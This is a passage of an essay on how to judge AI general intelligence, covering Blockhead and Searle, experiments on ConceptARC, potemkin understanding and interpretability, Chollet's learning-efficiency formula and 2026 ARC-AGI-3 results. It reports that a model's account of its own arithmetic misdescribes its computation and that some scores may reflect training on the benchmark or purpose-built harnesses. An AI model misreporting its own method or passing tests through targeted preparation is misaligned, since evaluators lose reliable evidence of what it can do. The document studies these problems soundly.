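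Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply two six-digit numbers and lets it write only the answer. Most adults would fail under the same rule, and we would give them paper rather than conclude that they cannot multiply. The tester should likewise let the model write out its working before counting the failure against it.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes that they treat as forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging machines by standards that suit only people. The first is to assume that a model failed because it lacks competence when something irrelevant caused the failure. The second is to conclude that a successful model is not really competent because it uses a method no human would use. Block's Martian example also illustrates why the second is a mistake.

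Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, responds to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that transformers cannot acquire the grasp of meaning that communication requires. Landgrebe and Smith said that children know a good deal before they learn their first language, such as the difference between an object and a process, while a transformer starts training without any such knowledge. Bonard answers that even if this is true of children, it shows only that people need the knowledge beforehand, and a network might acquire it during training.

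A tester who can always blame a failure on the conditions will never find a system incapable. Someone who attributes a failure to a cause irrelevant to the capability being tested should say what that cause is and what would happen without it, so that the tester can remove it and try again. For example, if a model still cannot multiply when it has room for its working, the failure can no longer be blamed on a lack of room.

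### The replies to the Nature comment

Critics of Chen and colleagues revived all of these arguments in 2026. Salvaggio blamed functionalism, but a functionalist can deny that Blockhead is intelligent, because functionalists also care how inner states affect one another, and a table of stored replies has few such states. Blockhead instead refutes behaviourism about intelligence, the view that the right behaviour, or the capacity for it, is enough.

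Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. Capraro reduced their case to three points in a post reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026). The first two are that people who claim AGI has arrived change its definition and mistake benchmark scores for the ability to handle novelty. The third, and the only one about inner workings, is that they ignore that the same output can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines".

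In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite as evidence an experiment that Quattrociocchi co-authored. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence about a controversial source was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when the uncertainty was flagged in the material. The three authors conclude that the models were going by what sounded plausible instead of assessing the evidence.

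That may be so, but the experimenters found the difference in what the models did. A test that scored confidence along with the rating would penalize models for being confident on thin evidence, however they reached the rating. Tests of performance could also detect most of the other faults that Quattrociocchi and colleagues list, such as sensitivity to the wording of prompts and trouble with long chains of reasoning. These are claims about what models could do in early 2026, and tests of later models can overturn them. Even the older definition they want to restore, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's from 2007, describes intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and sets no condition on how. Much of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' reply therefore calls for harder tests of capability, and a supporter of the capability criterion could agree with that.

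In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises an objection that better test results could not answer. He argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models alike, as black boxes to compare by their outputs. We built our concept of intelligence from human beings, he writes, and because we do not fully know how their minds work, we have no rival explanation of what they do. But engineers designed language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting tokens (words or pieces of words). Vannacci holds that this principle already sufficiently explains the models' behaviour, so to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does. In a longer version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by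 step without being mysterious in principle.

Searle had reasoned similarly. He wrote that we would naturally credit a humanlike robot with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

Vannacci is right that we bring different background knowledge to the two cases, and it should affect what we infer. But "token prediction" describes the task that engineers train a network to do, not how the trained network does it. Engineers do not write the steps it follows, as Bonard points out, and a network trained only to complete text might develop intermediate goals, such as working out what the writer meant. A model that correctly completes "7,823 + 4,567 =" is predicting tokens whether it has stored that sum or calculated it. The explanation that Vannacci calls sufficient fits both a lookup table and a general method, so we cannot use it to determine which one a model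 uses.

Vannacci's standard of proof is also too high. A full account of the mechanism of any physical system, including the brain, would explain its behaviour. If neuroscientists completed such an account, we would not decide that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people need no proof because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But the difference in how we treat people and machines would then depend on how the word got its meaning, not on whether we have another explanation of the behaviour.

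Chen and colleagues asked in their comment, which Daily Nous quotes, for fair comparisons that "avoid anthropocentric biases". This is a good answer to anyone who demands that a machine think the way people do. It does not answer the Blockhead objection, because that objection to a lookup table has nothing to do with whether the table resembles us. To answer it, Chen and colleagues need evidence that the models also succeed on problems whose answers the models could not have stored.

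Some of that evidence could come from inside the models. Reading ELIZA's 200 lines of code settled the question for that program, but nobody can read a large network that way. If interpretability research matures, the process measures that Morris and colleagues allow for could show whether a network multiplies by a general procedure or recalls stored products, and how closely its procedure resembles a person's. These measures would not persuade Searle, who assumed from the start that the complete program was available and still argued that nothing in the room understood Chinese.

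## Experiments on how systems reach correct answers

A tester who sets aside Searle's question about understanding may still want to know how a system reaches its answers, because the method may help predict what the system will do next. Two systems with the same score could behave very differently on new problems if one has a general method and the other relies on a coincidence in the test. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have looked for such differences by asking models to state their rules, making them use one idea in several ways, retraining them on related tasks and examining the networks directly.

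### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and were designed to be easy for people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for its rule as well as the finished grid.

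The models received the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. o3 got 75.6 percent of the puzzles right when it could run Python code. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73 percent right on their first attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91 percent of the same puzzles right and GPT-4 got 25 percent. The claim that o3 has caught up with people therefore probably depends on counting only first attempts.

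Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules by hand. Some captured the intended idea, some fitted every demonstration but missed the idea, and some did not fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations only because of a coincidence in the digits, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to choose the second-smallest of the rarest digits, which gave the right answer.

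o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 percent of its correct grids. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19 percent for Claude and about 7 percent for people. The human figure is slightly low because the researchers could not classify 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Excluding those rules raises it to about 9 percent.

The published percentages also let us calculate how often each kind of rule accompanied a correct answer. When o3 stated the intended rule, it got the grid right about 96 percent of the time. When it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations, it was right about 55 percent of the time. Gemini's figures were about 95 and 54 percent. Part of this gap is expected because the intended rule defines the correct answer, and harder puzzles may lead to both more unintended rules and more mistakes. Still, the models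 got the grid right more than half the time when they stated an unintended rule, and the score counted each of those correct grids as a full success.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures rather than digits, the score instead underestimated how often o3 found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40 percent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid on only 29 percent. It often misread the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

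A stated rule may not be the method a model used. Beger and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the grids followed from the rules that came with them. The rules are therefore good evidence about what a model will output, though not about how the network computes it. But they are less stable than the scores. On 48 test grids that each model attempted three times, the kind of rule stayed the same across all three attempts only about 55 percent of the time.

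These models are now old, but Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" in puzzles from a related benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs with the digits to 63 and 67 percent with the symbols. A solver that treated the digits only as labels for colours should not have lost so much, although unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a language model to read. The researchers thought of this test because they had read the rules and noticed how often the models did arithmetic on the colours.

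### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked why exams designed for people should be informative about models. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. They argue that it works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define haikus and write them incorrectly.

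Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in F that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with f* everywhere. A good exam asks keystone questions. But if a model's interpretation can fall outside F, the model may answer all of S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

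To look for it, they used the definition of a concept as the keystone. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40 percent of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified about 28 percent of examples, reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that it did not rhyme.

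The study's weak point is its comparison with people, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. They judged from examples that such people would not make these mistakes, but many students can recite a definition and still misapply it. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring several correct classifications before counting a model as having passed the keystone. With this stricter requirement, the models' later answers were only modestly better.

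Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, describe a failure that does look unlike a person's. They asked leading models of late 2025 to write an app for practising three chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but often set up illegal positions on it. A novice programmer might struggle to code the board but would probably check that the app let someone practise endgames. Mineault and colleagues suggest that models lack habits such as checking their own work because such habits rarely show up in the text that models learn from. They concede that a later model may well build the chess app correctly.

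The potemkin test has since reached newer models. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied it to the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They tested three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two others, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Besides solving each puzzle in the ordinary way, a model had to do five other things with its rule:

- write it as a computer program;
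- tell valid examples from invalid ones;
- make up a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The three proprietary models solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way. But the five models passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 percent of 50 newly written ones. Ranking the models by their ordinary scores also put some in the wrong order. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, 63 percent against MiniMax's 73, but passed all five extra tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax.

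These results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. A solver with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. Each task also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Some apparent failures to use a known rule are therefore failures to find the rule again. Beger and colleagues also report that when a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. But a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the low figure shows little by itself.

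### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

People could predict the motions of the planets well before they could explain them. Kepler described the orbits accurately in the early 1600s, and Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

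Researchers trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the paths of planets very accurately in systems it had not seen. They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, training the network a little further on a small amount of data from a new task and examining its predictions for cases the data did not cover. The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For two bodies, that force is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a network that already organised its predictions around masses and distances should need few examples.

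The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for an equation that fitted these predictions, they got a formula that looked nothing like Newton's, and it differed between samples of solar systems. They found something similar with networks trained on the board game Othello, which tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal. This is enough to predict legal moves, but not to reconstruct the board.

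The orbit network predicted orbits accurately, and nobody had trained it to predict forces. It might have found some other correct description, such as Kepler's ellipses, from which forces are harder to learn. The probe therefore measures how well a network's knowledge fits the theory the researchers had in mind. The result is still useful, because nobody could have told from the network's score on orbits how badly it would do on a closely related task.

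### Two networks that draw the same picture

In the experiments so far, the systems' behaviour eventually revealed how they reached their answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose outputs were practically the same for every input. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a point as input and returning the colour at that point, so anyone can check its entire behaviour by looking at the picture.

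Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks to draw the same images by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections step by step to reduce its error. The two kinds of network were quite different inside. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth or make an eye wink. Similar changes in the conventionally trained network distorted the skull in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that the network splits up things that belong together and mixes things that should be separate.

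They suspect that large language models have the same problem and that it makes them worse at learning and at creative work. The experiment doesn't show this, because the networks are tiny, each draws only one image, and people had guided the Picbreeder ones through a long and unusual history. It does show that networks people have actually built can behave identically while being organised very differently inside, whereas Block needed an impossible machine to make a similar point.

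### General methods inside models

Looking inside a network can also show that it uses a better method than a sceptic would expect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total, while another calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95. Some of the same components were also active in very different settings, such as calculating the year of a journal volume from its number.

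This method uses stored facts about single digits, as a child does, but combines them to cover sums the network need not have stored. It is general, but it is not the method schools teach. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one. This is a reason for caution about the ConceptARC study, because a stated rule can predict the answer perfectly and still misdescribe the computation.

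Lindsey and colleagues tested some of their explanations by changing the network. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using an intermediate step that also works for other states, although they found a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well. Their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

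Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found signs of general ideas in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, they wrote a program that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles and examined the model's internal state after it had read each puzzle's examples. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar states. A puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle sharing an operation with it than to that of one that didn't 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure barely fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

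Yet the same model was unreliable. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and the model solved at least one on 93 percent of puzzles but all ten on only 23 percent. A general idea found inside a network may have little effect on its behaviour. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed, so they cannot say whether the model relies on these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

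### Whether better tests would be enough

A defender of the capability criterion can answer most of this evidence by pointing out that the defects showed up in the systems' behavior. New symbols exposed GPT-5.2's reliance on digits, extra tasks separated Kimi from MiniMax, and the orbit network predicted force poorly. If the original tests missed these weaknesses, the defender can call for better tests without adding a condition about inner workings to the definition of AGI.

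This is persuasive as a point about the definition. "Capability" was never supposed to mean success on one narrow test, and a system that fails when the colours are renamed has a smaller capability than its score suggested. Extra tests that take little effort can also reveal a lot. In the *PotARCin* experiments, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of each of 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five extra tasks. It failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles, usually within the first two new versions.

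But testers have to choose their tests in advance and can run only so many. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000. A thousand randomly chosen tests have about a 90 percent chance of finding no failure, yet if the system handles a million requests a day, it would fail about a hundred times a day. Running more random tests is an inefficient way to find such a fault. A tester who knows something about the mechanism may know where to look.

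*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows the problem in a toy game where the right answer can be calculated for every case. The network has to predict what kind of board comes next. The odds depend on a hidden switch, which each board turns on, turns off or leaves alone. The networks' average error was minute on ordinary sequences, but on specially constructed ones the worst error was about as large as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. Some of these sequences had eight boards in a row that leave the switch alone, which happens by chance in ordinary play only about once in 65,000 tries. The networks misread boards mostly when a total lay close to the cutoff between two categories, so someone who knows about the cutoffs can test there directly.

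Inspecting a network's internal state can also help predict how it will do on a task before anyone tests it. Every board in Tsiokos's game has five totals, but only one matters for the prediction the network makes. Using a simple classifier on the network's internal state, Tsiokos could identify that total 97 to 98 percent of the time, but the other four only 5 to 10 percent. This would give a tester good reason to doubt that the network could handle a task that needed the other totals, although the information might be there in a form that the classifier cannot read. His networks are tiny compared with a language model, and he leaves open whether the same holds for larger systems.

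When testers can run only a few tests, varying the kind of test helps, but perhaps not by much. Beger and colleagues compared giving GPT-5.4 five different tasks on a puzzle with giving it one kind of task five times. The varied set exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials and the repeated set in 20.2 percent. Without the task of making up new examples, the rates were nearly the same, at 15.0 and 14.4 percent. Because variety alone helps so little, it matters more that testers have some idea of what might be wrong, which the stated rules provided in the ConceptARC study.

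The picture-drawing networks are a harder case for the defender, because no further input could reveal the difference between them. A defender can reply that they therefore have the same capability, which is true for drawing that picture. The difference would matter if the networks had to learn a variation, such as the same skull with its mouth open. A tester can measure that too, provided the test covers how a system learns as well as what it can already do.

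## Judging a system by how efficiently it learns

Some researchers would mainly test learning. They look only at behaviour, as Morris and colleagues recommend, but when they interpret a score they take into account how much the system knew at the start and how much practice it needed. Their criterion falls between judging by capability and judging by process. Two systems with the same score can get different verdicts even if nobody has examined how either one works internally.

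### How engineers can buy skill

The best-known argument for judging a system by how efficiently it learns comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that engineers can get a system to any level of skill at a task if they have unlimited training data or can build in as much knowledge as they like. The system's score on that task is then little evidence of how well it would cope with something new.

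Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it and could probably have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have written in the knowledge, or it may have played more games than a person could in many lifetimes. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

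Chollet used this to answer a common complaint, that people stop calling something intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. He thought the sceptics about chess programs were right, because the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the program. The same idea also answers Chen and colleagues' comparison of fast and slow learners of chess, since in his view equally good play does not show equal intelligence.

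### Chollet's formula

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it uses. In simplified form, his formula for a single task is:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He measured all three terms against the length of the shortest computer program that does the task at the required level:

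- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of that solution that the practice cases do not supply. It is 0 if the simplest way of handling the practice cases also handles the test, and close to 1 if practice gives almost no guidance.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts practising.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. A system that fails to absorb a lesson and has to see it again pays for it again, so this term can exceed 1.

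Suppose two programs, A and B, learn an unfamiliar card game. Both win 60 percent of their matches against club players, on deals unlike those they practised with, and the gap between practice and test is the same for both. But B's makers built in half of what a good player needs to know, and B still needed more than three times as much relevant information as A.

| Program | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
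|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4 |

Counting wins would rate the programs equal, but Chollet's formula gives A a score almost four times higher. If both had practised on the deals used in the test, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and the formula would give both a score of zero however well they played.

The full formula also includes the level of skill reached, and averages over the ways a system might be trained and over a chosen range of tasks, so the result always depends on that range. The formula sets no condition on mechanism, so a brain and a network that learn equally efficiently get the same result. But to measure priors strictly, a tester has to know what the system contains at the start, and so still needs some knowledge of its inner workings.

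### Universal intelligence and Wang's definition

Chollet was departing from a purely behavioural measure. The older definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues wanted to restore, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, has a mathematical version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, gave it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

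Here π is the agent, the system under test, defined only by how likely it is to take each action after a given history. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game with points. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments get more weight. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

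If only three environments existed, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5, more than the 0.375 scored by an agent that earned the full reward in only the other two. Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this rule will do better on average when simple environments count for more.

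Nobody can calculate Υ, because no general procedure finds K. To show that a program is the shortest for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no method can always identify them. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure.

Slow learning usually lowers an agent's universal intelligence, since the agent misses rewards while it learns, but relying on built-in knowledge does not lower it. An agent whose designers gave it the rules of thousands of simple games scores as well as one that works out the rules itself and collects the same reward.

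Pei Wang took a third approach, defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means the system has limited processing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A program that looks up the best move in a complete table is not intelligent by this definition, however well it plays, because it already has all the knowledge it needs. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is not intelligent by this definition either, because it would need unlimited computing power. Wang's definition sets a condition that a system either meets or fails to meet, and does not provide a score.

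### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's formula also uses the length of the shortest program, so he could not calculate its terms either. Instead, he designed a test to control them. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. Each puzzle has only a handful of examples, which keeps experience low, and its own rule, which keeps generalisation difficulty high. The rules draw only on "core knowledge" that people acquire very early, such as knowing that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. People and machines should therefore need roughly the same priors.

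Progress was slow at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 percent, partly by training a network further during the test. The foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine more steps and take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The best competition score that year was 24 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

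The foundation doubts that these gains came only from better learning. Developers can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The model's skill would then come from extensive practice, as Chollet described. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, although the prompt did not specify which colour each digit stood for. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC-AGI data, but it does not show how much practice the model had or whether anyone had targeted the test.

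A different experiment relied on priors. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver with no neural network. They wrote pattern-matchers for core knowledge into it, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at about 30 seconds of processor time each. Chollet's standard allows this built-in knowledge because people have it too, but it would not allow a pattern-matcher written for one particular kind of puzzle.

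### How ARC-AGI-3 counts the cost of learning

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by experimenting and then win. Each game has a series of levels, which combine earlier ideas in harder ways. The foundation made 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

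The score depends on how many actions a system takes. Exploration and execution both require actions, so their total number stands in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the total.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. To set the human baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the players who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle player's count, or the third-place player's count when four or five people finished. At launch the foundation used a tougher baseline, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

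To score a level, the tester divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. Later levels get more weight. Suppose a system plays a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
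| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 out of 15, so the system gets 36.7 percent for the game, although it completed four of the five levels. If it had completed all five but taken twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, it would have scored 25 percent. A system that beats the human baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which is capped so that it can't make up for levels the system never completed. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

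Squaring makes low scores even lower. A system that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in three times the human number of actions, would score about 0.7 percent. A single human volunteer who played every game would probably also score well below 100 percent. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two people out of ten finished each game, so as many as eight in ten may have failed to finish some games.

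### Scores from March to December 2026

At launch, no leading model reached 1 percent. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores for three models that followed over the next few months, the best of which reached 7.8 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for that model. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives results that the foundation released on 4 December.

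| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| By July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
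| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures for commercial models come from a small news site. A press release from one of the winning teams, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the date of the announcement and the team's score of 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but does not cover the commercial models.

The two columns show the difference between testing a model and testing a whole system. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including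 TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though the two models used different harnesses.

OpenAI had already complained about the official setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with its earlier reasoning retained and its history condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 38.3 percent for this setup. That is nearly five times the official 7.8 percent, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but software built for the benchmark was not.

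His distinction follows from the argument about buying skill. A harness designed around particular games contains its designers' knowledge of them. In the foundation's tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Retaining a model's reasoning adds no knowledge of the games but gives the model something closer to human players' memory, so the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing how efficiently models and people learn. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed on it too.

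At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game, and failed when they did not. If that pattern holds, counting actions adds less to a count of completed levels than its designers expected.

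### What the score leaves out

Counting actions captures only part of what Chollet wanted to measure. Priors and experience have no agreed units in practice, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) notes that researchers could quantify them in different ways. ARC-AGI-3's designers did use program length to check that two games were different enough. They tested whether one program that solved both games could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check limits how much a system can carry over from one ARC-AGI-3 game to another, but it does not measure what the system brings from elsewhere.

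That omission matters most for models that have trained on vast amounts of text, code and perhaps games. Chollet's formula counts this training in the denominator, as priors if measurement starts when the finished model first takes the test, or as experience if it starts with the untrained network. The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves the training out. It also leaves out people's upbringing and evolution, so the omission is at least even-handed. But the score then measures only how much more experience a system needs for a new game after everything it has already learned.

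Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on that benchmark. The Decoder reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. There, Opus 5 roughly tied with two other models, including Claude Fable 5, which had scored clearly lower on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his benchmark cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Witness is only one private benchmark, but this kind of evidence is needed to distinguish better learning from better preparation.

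The measure also leaves out other resources, because the foundation deliberately reduced time, computing, data and risk to a single count of actions. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human volunteers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a volunteer's brain activity would cost less than a cent for a 90-minute session. Someone who follows Wang in treating limited resources as part of intelligence would not call this human-level efficiency, even though Astra needed fewer actions.

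Critics also doubt that puzzles and games measure general intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores were not reliably better at practical language tasks or more popular in LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Votes are a poor measure of ability because people may prefer an answer for its tone, but the mismatch with practical tasks is harder to dismiss. Dhar and colleagues would measure average performance over a broad range of tasks and how it falls as the tasks get harder. This is similar to universal intelligence, except that the tester's choice of tasks replaces the weights for simplicity, so the result would depend heavily on that choice.

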